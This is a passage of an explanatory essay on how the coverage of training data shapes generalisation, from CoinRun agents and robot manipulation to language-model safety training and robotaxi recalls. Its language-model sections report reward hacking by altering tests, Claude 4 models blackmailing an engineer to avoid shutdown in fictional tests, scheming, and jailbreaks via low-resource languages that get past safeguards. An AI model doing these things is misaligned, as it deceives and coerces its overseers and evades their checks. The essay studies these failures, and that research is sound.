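The simplest way to train such a component is behaviour cloning, in which it learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by copying an expert's recorded demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. If the expert never held the object that way, the demonstrations don't show how to continue, so the robot's next action is likely to be wrong too. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) classes this as covariate shift, although here the policy's own actions cause the shift.

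A simple worst case shows how fast such errors add up. Suppose a policy makes an error with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, and after its first error gets every later step wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.01% and T = 1,000, the expected number of wrong steps is about 50 in the worst case. It would be 0.1 if the policy could recover immediately after each error. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the worst-case number.

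According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors grow at most with the square of the task length when actions are discrete, but can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. For example, if a policy's imperfect corrections enlarge a deviation by 5% at each step, a 1 mm error becomes 13 cm after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) found that this can happen even in a stable system, where a small disturbance would die out by itself. The instability comes from the feedback between the system and a slightly wrong policy.

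More recordings of flawless driving do not add the missing situations. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the policy acts, the expert gives the right action for the situations the policy reached, and researchers add these answers to the training data. Researchers can also disturb the expert during the demonstrations so that the recordings include recoveries. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* reports that expert data with good coverage prevented errors from compounding even in unstable systems. Good coverage for a component that acts therefore has to include situations near the expert's path as well as those on it.

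### The number of training levels

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, so it trains on the consequences of its own mistakes. But it trains only in the environments its developers provide. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues studied how many environments an agent needs. They built CoinRun, a video game in which a program can generate any number of levels. The agent starts at the left, must avoid obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin at the right end.

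Each agent trained on a set of between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so the comparison varied the number of different levels but not the amount of experience. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agents completed.

| Training levels | Three-layer network: training levels | Three-layer network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
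|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The deeper network had no advantage on new levels after training on 100 levels, but it did more than 17 points better than the shallower one after training on 4,000. The number of training levels an agent needs therefore depends on its network, and also on the task. In randomly generated mazes, a deeper network with added memory still did 12 points worse on new mazes than on the 16,000 it trained on, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

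In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), the researchers extended the test to Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They found that agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as many older game benchmarks did. In most games, these agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels.

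These counts come from small networks by today's standards. The experiments are also limited because the training and test levels came from the same generator, and adding more levels would not change that. The agent with an unlimited supply played about two million different CoinRun levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the end, and tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other.

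Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. For example, a robot might carry a cup smoothly to where the table used to be. The researchers distinguish this from a loss of ability, in which the agent gets stuck or runs into an obstacle or, in this example, drops the cup. They argue that the wrong goal may be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes, whereas an incapable one can only cause accidents.

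To distinguish the two failures, the researchers compared how well an agent's path could be explained by pursuit of some goal or by fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. In a small grid, paths to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for paths from a policy that had only memorised one route. The researchers generated these paths with simple rules and note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

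A success rate alone may not reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the route to the end often passes through the coin. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead varied the range of positions where the coin could appear. Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level later collected coins anywhere. The training data therefore had to break the link between the coin and the end of the level, but did not have to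 cover every position.

A little variety in training does not always stop an agent from relying on an unintended cue. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the agent's goal, a piece of cheese, at random within a region in one corner. The agent kept using the corner as a cue until that region was quite large.

It is also hard to predict which cue an agent will follow. One of their agents, trained to reach a yellow line, had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency in 108 maze agents with a different set of objects.

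Brown and Young trained 12 of their agents to reach one object and the other 96 to reach one object and then another. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, although training had never rewarded such preferences. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the agent's final preferences. Two agents can therefore pursue different goals even when their training data has identical coverage.

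### Choosing training levels by regret

Developers could search for levels that expose a wrong goal instead of waiting for them to appear by chance. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analysed why ordinary training can leave a wrong goal uncorrected. Suppose a mouse can score between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 from its average score, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can produce this mouse.

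Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best achievable score in a level and the agent's actual score. A mouse that ignores moved cheese has high regret in those levels, so a program that selects high-regret levels will keep presenting them. They proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average score on any mix of the levels considered is within ε of the best possible for that mix.

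The experiments tested the idea in three simple games. With random sampling, agents learned the wrong goal until the share of levels that exposed it reached about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when that share was 1%. The strongest method also edited high-regret levels to create similar ones, and it calculated the best score exactly. It was robust at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

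The exact calculation is possible only because the games are simple. When the same method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than random sampling in a game where agents collect keys to open chests. Chests were scarce in the levels that expose the wrong goal, so the agent rarely scored high by chance, and the method underestimated the agent's regret. If no training level exposes the wrong goal, the method works only if its edits can create such a level. The reward must also be correct in those rare levels, which developers may not have thought about.

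### Domain randomisation

The random sampling in this comparison is a form of domain randomisation. In robotics, this means training a component in a simulator while randomly varying properties such as colours, lighting, camera position or friction. If these properties vary widely enough, the real world may look like one more variation to the component.

In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter. Only the detector was trained, however, so the result doesn't show that a policy trained in simulation can control a real robot without its errors compounding.

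Like augmentation, randomisation protects only against the changes that developers think to include, and CoinRun's generator never moved the coin.

### Robots in new places

Some researchers collect demonstrations in many real places instead of using a simulator. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) is based on more than 40,000 demonstrations that people recorded with hand-held grippers. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers varied the number of environments, objects and demonstrations separately, and tested the policies in more than 15,000 runs on real robots. Testers scored each run from 0 to 1 without choosing which policy they were testing.

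The shortfall from a perfect score followed an approximate power law,

1 − score ≈ β × X^α,

where X is the number of training environments, objects, or pairs of an environment with its own object, and α is negative. The researchers fitted β and α separately for each case. For the mouse task, they predicted that a score of 0.99 in new places with new objects would take 1,191 pairs. The score with 32 pairs was 0.933, so the prediction implies an α of roughly −0.5, which means that quadrupling the number of pairs halves the shortfall. The prediction extends far beyond the data, because each fit used only six points, from 1 to 32. The researchers also had too few points to estimate an error that more data would never remove. If there is such an error, 0.99 may be out of reach.

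Performance followed no clear power law in the number of demonstrations. It stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per pair (400 for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32). Adding environments improved performance even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the gain came from variety.

The researchers then used 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each to train policies for two more tasks. They tested the policies for all four tasks in eight new environments with new objects, five times in each environment.

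| Task | Average success | Standard deviation between environments |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring water | 85.0% | 19.4 points |
| Placing a mouse | 92.5% | 9.7 points |
| Folding a towel | 87.5% | 17.1 points |
| Unplugging a charger | 90.0% | 14.1 points |

Four people collected the data for the two new tasks in one afternoon. The result is strong for so little work, but a robot that fails once in ten attempts would be unsafe wherever a failure could injure someone. The low number of environments also depends on earlier training, because the policies used the pre-trained image network DINOv2. When the researchers trained the same type of network from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

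### Variety that helps and variety that hurts

Later studies also find that new scenes are valuable, but that other kinds of variety can be useless or harmful. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) pre-trained three versions of a robot policy on equally large samples of a dataset with over a million recordings. They then trained each version further on four target tasks, such as folding shorts and making a sandwich.

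| Pre-training sample | Average score |
|---|---|
| All recordings from 10% of the scenes | 0.33 |
| The 10% of tasks most relevant to the targets | 0.36 |
| 10% of the recordings of every task | 0.46 |

The broad sample gave the best result even though only 59.2% of its recordings showed the skills that the target tasks needed, compared with 71.1% in the sample of relevant tasks.

Variety among robots mattered less. A policy pre-trained on one type of robot adapted to others at least as well as one pre-trained on a collection that included the test robot. The single-robot data were also of higher quality, so varied robots may still be useful even though they are not essential. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that researchers still don't know which problems on a new robot they can solve with more data and which will need engineering work on that robot.

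Variety among the people giving demonstrations could reduce performance. Shi and colleagues distinguish differences in path, which can be useful alternative strategies, from differences in speed, which make the same movement look like several different ones. Removing the differences in speed improved performance by 15%, as much as using 2.5 times the pre-training data.

*EgoVerse* (2026) seems to conflict with this, since it found that, for a fixed amount of data, more demonstrators improved a model's predictions of the recorded movements of people it had not seen. But examples from more people should improve those predictions whether or not they help a robot finish the task. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning* found that this kind of prediction error often did not correlate with success on a real robot. The same caution applies to *EgoVerse*'s conclusion that variety of scenes is the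 most reliable source of improvement, although the tests on real robots support that conclusion.

*Geometric Entropy* (2026) found that success on one task first rose and then fell as the demonstrated paths became more varied. With little variety, the demonstrations kept to a narrow corridor, and the policy couldn't recover if it started outside it. Once a policy had largely mastered a task, further variety mostly interfered with its performance.

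*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, which reports the newest experiment (November 2026), compared two methods of improving an existing robot policy. The benefits depended on what was varied in training. Training with one object in more scenes raised success in unseen scenes by 36.5 points with one method and 31 with the other. On unseen objects, both methods made the policy worse than the original, and only one recovered as the number of scenes grew. Training on more objects eventually helped with unseen objects, but the better method did worse than the original policy with one and four training objects and overtook it only with eight.

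### Datasets made of separate fragments

Large robot datasets often combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings. They found that each part of the collection varies little and hardly overlaps with the others. In a simulated scene, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

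The cause resembles the scanner shortcut in chest X-rays. If each laboratory has its own camera angle and its own tasks, the angle reveals which task is likely, and a policy can ignore the instruction. For two equally large parts with no viewpoints or tasks in common, Xing and colleagues measure the link between viewpoint and task by

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of four entropies, those of the viewpoints and of the tasks in each part. If each part has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1, its maximum. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the link falls to 0.33. The viewpoint still reveals with certainty which part a recording comes from, but that is now a smaller share of what the policy has to know to choose the right task.

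In simulation, the researchers trained policies on data that paired each of two ranges of viewpoints with its own object positions, then tested them with the pairings swapped. Policies that had always failed this test began to succeed when the training viewpoints varied more within each range, or when the two ranges were closer together.

More viewpoints had the opposite effect when the researchers tied each one to a single task. Going from 2 viewpoints to 10 in this way reduced one policy's success on swapped pairings to zero. Coverage would have appeared to improve if measured by the number of viewpoints. Measuring it by task-viewpoint pairs would have revealed the problem, because with ten tasks, the data went from containing 10 of 20 possible pairs to 10 of 100.

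Xing and colleagues also tested a remedy on a real robot arm. They trained π₀, a policy pre-trained on large robot datasets, on demonstrations with one object filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials and often carried out the task that had been paired with that viewpoint in training. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success on the swapped pairings rose to 75%, even though the training data still lacked those pairings. Using software instead to generate the missing views of the original recordings raised success from 20% to 55%.

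The third object added demonstrations as well as a link between the two viewpoints, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

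## Experiments that vary the safety training of language models

A language model accepts any message a person can type, so researchers cannot list all its possible inputs the way they can list the viewpoints and tasks in a robot dataset and count the missing pairs. The inputs vary in language, topic, format, conversation length and kind of task. Some models also work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to send emails or run code. The output of each tool becomes part of the model's next input.

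A coverage percentage for a language model would describe only the categories its developers had listed. If they distinguished 100 languages, 50 topics, ten formats, five ranges of conversation length and four levels of access to tools, they would have a million combinations, far fewer than the 55 million cells of VerticalCAS. The VerticalCAS cells include everything within the ranges of its five inputs, but 50 topics can't include every subject people ask about, and users can mix languages or invent a format. Researchers therefore tend to leave a known language, format or kind of misbehaviour out of the training and test the model on it.

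The data varied in these experiments come from safety training, which follows pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to continue vast amounts of text. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, describes the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example conversations in which an assistant declines harmful requests and helps with harmless ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each, usually from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer.

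### Gaps between languages

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that safety training in English did not protect GPT-4 equally in other languages. They translated unsafe requests into low-resource languages, for which developers have little training text. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), this raised the share of requests that got past the model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that the share stayed below 15% in high-resource languages.

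Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that even users who weren't trying to obtain harmful content were about three times as likely to get it in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. An earlier study that *LSR* cites found that reinforcement learning from human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. If the rate of harmful output started at 40% in both groups, the same training would lower it to 22% and 32%, creating a gap between them.

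The gap persisted in models newer than those of 2023. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined the internal signal that accompanies refusals in English. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, harmful requests produced less than 10% of that signal for most combinations of language and model. Literal translations and locally adapted versions of the same request had almost identical internal representations, which the researchers take as a sign that the models represent the harmful idea but don't connect it to refusal. However, this similarity is between two non-English versions of a request, not between either version and the English original. A weak internal signal also doesn't necessarily mean a low refusal rate, since a model might refuse through another mechanism.

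Developers have responded by covering more languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* mentions two guard models (classifiers that flag unsafe conversations) that reportedly cover 17 and 119 languages. Much of the multilingual data for such classifiers is machine-translated from English, so it covers the harms that English speakers wrote about. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a model that told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe. A translated dataset could include Hausa without mentioning any of those products.

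Several studies in the review support the view that content matters more than the count of languages or examples:

- A team that built a classifier for Singapore found that naively translated training data made it worse.
- Another team generated 386,000 samples in nine languages, adapted them to local cultures and had native speakers check them. The resulting classifier did better on non-English tests than classifiers trained on translated English data, and it also worked in languages outside its training set.
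- For Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered examples matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones.

Further training on harmless text in a new language can also weaken a model's existing safeguards, so developers need to repeat the safety tests after adapting a model for new users.

The size of the remaining gap is uncertain. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) objects that most multilingual tests only record whether a model refuses or complies. These tests miss cases where a model quietly accepts a dangerous premise, and poor grammar can be counted as poor safety in languages the model writes badly. The models that Lemofouet and colleagues name, such as GPT-4, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5, are also well behind the leading models of late 2026, so their results can't show how wide the gap is in current models.

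### Chat training and agent tasks

Safety training in one format can also leave misbehaviour in another. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, for example by altering a program's tests instead of repairing the program. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that the researchers trained a model on synthetic documents and in the company's real coding environments. The model became misaligned, acting against its developers' intentions well beyond the coding tasks. After safety training on chat-like prompts, it still misbehaved in agent tasks, a failure that a test made up only of chats can't find.

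*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports an experiment in which a model learned to exploit its scoring and sometimes found new ways to do so in new environments, but did not become misaligned more broadly.

Anthropic's released models had a similar gap. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, other training might have had harmful side effects, or the safety training might have had gaps that let the model fall back on what it had learned in pre-training.

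Kutasov and colleagues now attribute most of the problem to the third possible cause. Nearly all of the Claude 4 safety training consisted of chats without tools, while the blackmail scenario required the model to act as an agent. Further reinforcement learning improved the model's behaviour, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning had caused the problem. The model also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go.

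To test whether more varied training would help, the researchers altered some of the chat exercises. They kept the users' requests the same but added descriptions of tools and replaced short or missing background instructions with longer, more varied ones. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present in the conversation, so the model still got no practice at working alone. Its behaviour in the agent scenarios nevertheless improved faster than with the plain chats, by a small but noticeable margin. Since the requests did not change, the new format is the likely cause, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the instructions.

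### Training on test cases and on advice

Kutasov and colleagues also compared several sets of example conversations. They measured the average rate of misconduct across three fictional scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The most obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant does nothing wrong. The table gives each set's approximate size in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

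| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the assistant avoids misconduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the assistant also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

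The second and third sets show the same kinds of situation and the same correct behaviour, yet one cut misconduct by about a third and the other by more than four fifths. The researchers produced the answers with reasons by giving the model extra instructions, such as to think about its obligations and act openly, which they removed before training. Part of the comparison gave similar results when every set had 8,000 conversations, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

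The advice set resembles the test much less than the test-like data does. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the assistant what to do. The assistant faces no dilemma itself and takes no action. This set matched the best result from the test-like data with about 1/28 as much text.

The success of the added training depended heavily on the quality of the answers. In the last step of producing the training data, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should think and act. When the researchers skipped this step but kept the same situations, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

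A broader automated audit then tested the models on scenarios that were not copies of the training data. Training on scenarios like those in the earlier test did not reduce misconduct in this audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of models trained on the 30-million-token and 85-million-token sets of test-like scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues argue that the blackmail was a symptom of a wider failure, and that training on near copies of the test reduces the blackmail without correcting that failure. A model could fit every test-like example with a rule such as "refuse the tempting option in a scenario built like this one", a shortcut that gives no guidance in other kinds of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues have not shown that the model learned this particular rule.

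Training on near copies of a test's scenarios also makes the test less useful, because a low rate of misbehaviour on it no longer indicates good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

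In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Neither dealt specifically with blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related series, the rate kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories were necessary. They wrote many of the stories to show a character with good "mental health", but think that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

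Training aimed at a particular failure can have broader benefits. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to mitigate ten failures, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general ability, which may have ruled out fixes that suit only one test.

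### Adding kinds of failure to a classifier

A classifier makes it easier to measure how well training on some failures prepares a model for others. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models on about 85,000 conversations with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". They left out seven kinds of failure and built a test set for each:

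- answers to requests designed to get around safeguards;
- false claims that a tool had worked;
- hidden use of tools;
- insecure computer code;
- scheming, in which the assistant notices that it may be under test and changes its behaviour to pursue a harmful long-term plan;
- extreme flattery;
- attempts to control the user.

The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations would trigger it. A guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, flagged 90.8% of unsafe conversations of familiar kinds, but an average of about 31% across the seven new kinds. Among the new kinds, the share flagged ranged from 82.7% for controlling behaviour to zero for insecure code.

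Feng and colleagues then added some of the test sets to the training data. Training on one of the two sets about deceptive tool use improved recall on the other, but possibly only because the two sets are similar. To look for a benefit from diversity itself, they compared two ways of using the same six sets to catch the seventh kind of failure. In the first, they trained six guard models, each with a different one of the sets added, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six models flagged it. In the second, they trained a single guard model on all six sets together.

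Suppose two guard models are each trained with a different added set of data. Out of 100 unsafe conversations of a new kind, one model catches 20 and the other catches 30, with 10 caught by both, so together they catch 40. If a single model trained on both sets catches 60, the extra 20 can't be explained by how closely the new conversations resemble either set alone, so the model must have learned something more general from the combination.

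The single model did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but the two methods gave similar results on most other kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues conclude that diversity helps with some new failures, but that developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

The comparison may understate the benefit of diversity. Each of the six separate models raises false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could raise them on up to 6%, while the single model stays at 1%. Equal recall with fewer false alarms would be an improvement. But the single model trained on 8,000 to 9,700 added examples and each separate model on at most 2,203, so some of the single model's advantage may come from the amount of data rather than its diversity. Neither problem explains why the gains were large for two kinds of failure and small for most others.

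### Number of situations, similarity and reasons

If the number of situations determined the result, the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios should have prepared Claude for the audit better than the 3 million tokens of advice, unless the scenarios were all much alike. Counting conversations doesn't show whether they were, because thousands of scenarios with the same structure may add little variety, just as successive frames from one street do.

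A study by OpenAI gives more support to broad coverage. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新论文* (2026), a Chinese news report, the researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations from 12 fields, including medicine, education and law. Training on these conversations rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on only the usual data, with the same amount of computation. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, describe the result as broad improvements on several safety benchmarks. They reproduced it with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, which also improved in fields that the new training had left out. The effect was much weaker in other models, perhaps because the training conversations were not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.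 Both experiments added a new kind of data and did not vary the number of fields, so they don't show that 12 fields work better than three.

The training data's similarity to the test probably explains much of the improvement in the guard models. It can't explain why training on advice in a chat changed how Claude acted as an agent, or why that training worked better than training on scenarios that closely resembled the test.

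The third explanation is that some data teach reasons that apply in other situations. Examples of good behaviour often fit more than one rule, as they did for the game agents that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin, and theory suggests that the variety of tasks can determine which rule a transformer learns. Data that explain the reasons for good behaviour might determine this more directly. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss the principles a model should follow, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which principles the documents described, so the examples alone did not determine what the models learned.

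The reasons given in the answers seem to best explain the large differences between Claude's training sets, but they are not sufficient. The 85-million-token set also included ethical reasoning, but it did worse than the advice in the audit. Both the reasons and how much the training data differs from the test may matter. The answers with reasons may also have been better in other ways, such as being more careful or more consistent in tone. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers could keep the situations, actions and answer lengths the same, and compare relevant reasons with equally polished but irrelevant ones.

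Later experience at Anthropic has been less encouraging than the results from May. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is one team's assessment, not a controlled experiment, but the team had spent much of its recent time investigating misbehaviour in Anthropic's newer models. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods might become less effective as models grow more capable. They recommend judging each remedy by tests unlike the training data, although these tests also contain only scenarios that somebody has thought of.

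## Failures of deployed systems on unusual inputs

Recall notices and accident reports describe failures on inputs met in real use, but they seldom state what a component was trained on. A company that recalls a vehicle in the United States must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, on a form with a field for the cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote in that field that, below 0.5 metres per second, its vehicle might not detect a person lying right beside it. This entry gives the conditions for the failure but not its cause. In three reports from 2026, on flooded roads, construction zones and smoke, Waymo and Zoox left the field blank. None of the three mentions training data, so attributing these failures to missing training examples is an inference.

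Several other causes can produce the same failure:

- *Sensors.* Smoke can block a camera's view, however many smoky images the developers collected.
- *Hand-written rules.* A learned component may recognise a scene correctly, and a rule may then choose the wrong action.
- *Maps.* The car may rely on a map that shows an open road where workers have closed it.
- *System design.* The software may discard a police officer's signal as soon as a van hides the officer.

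Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras, radar and laser sensors with detailed maps and a few large learned models, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

### Flooded roads and smoke

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. At least part of the failure was therefore in how the car acted after it detected the water.

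Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain. It used weather controls and map changes to keep its 3,791 cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high, and it temporarily suspended service in San Antonio, as TTNews reported. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. The report lists only one event. The restriction protects passengers whatever the cause was, but if the cars avoid flooded roads, no one can tell from their driving whether they would now stop at one.

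On 20 June, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene in Las Vegas (location from Quartz, 2026). Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had yet marked it off with cones. Zoox wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that the vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox released new software to all 105 of its vehicles on 15 July. The company had found no similar events, so there was little experience to check the fix against.

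An earlier example of a condition that developers might forget to include in an ODD was a smoke-filled street. Zoox had considered smoke, since it described the update as improving an "existing capability" to detect it, but its data may have lacked smoke this thick. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the recall, the top US auto safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers.

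### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes returned after a recall and two software updates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the fleet's software, and resumes freeway driving from 25 June |
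| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more cases of cars in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo releases another update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on Route 101 |
| 10 November | One car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers the spring events, Waymo said that in the Bay Area cases its cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Missing training examples could explain a failure to recognise the zone. The other explanation concerns how the system weighs one danger against another, which engineers can set by hand or leave to training.

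The June remedy addressed both explanations. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made remote staff better able to help. Because Waymo made all these changes together, even a complete success would not have shown which one was responsible.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe the autumn events, and the latter quotes the second recall report. According to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that cars kept entering construction zones despite the corrective steps Waymo took after May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city.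 It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but at the end of November its only remedy was still to stay off freeways.

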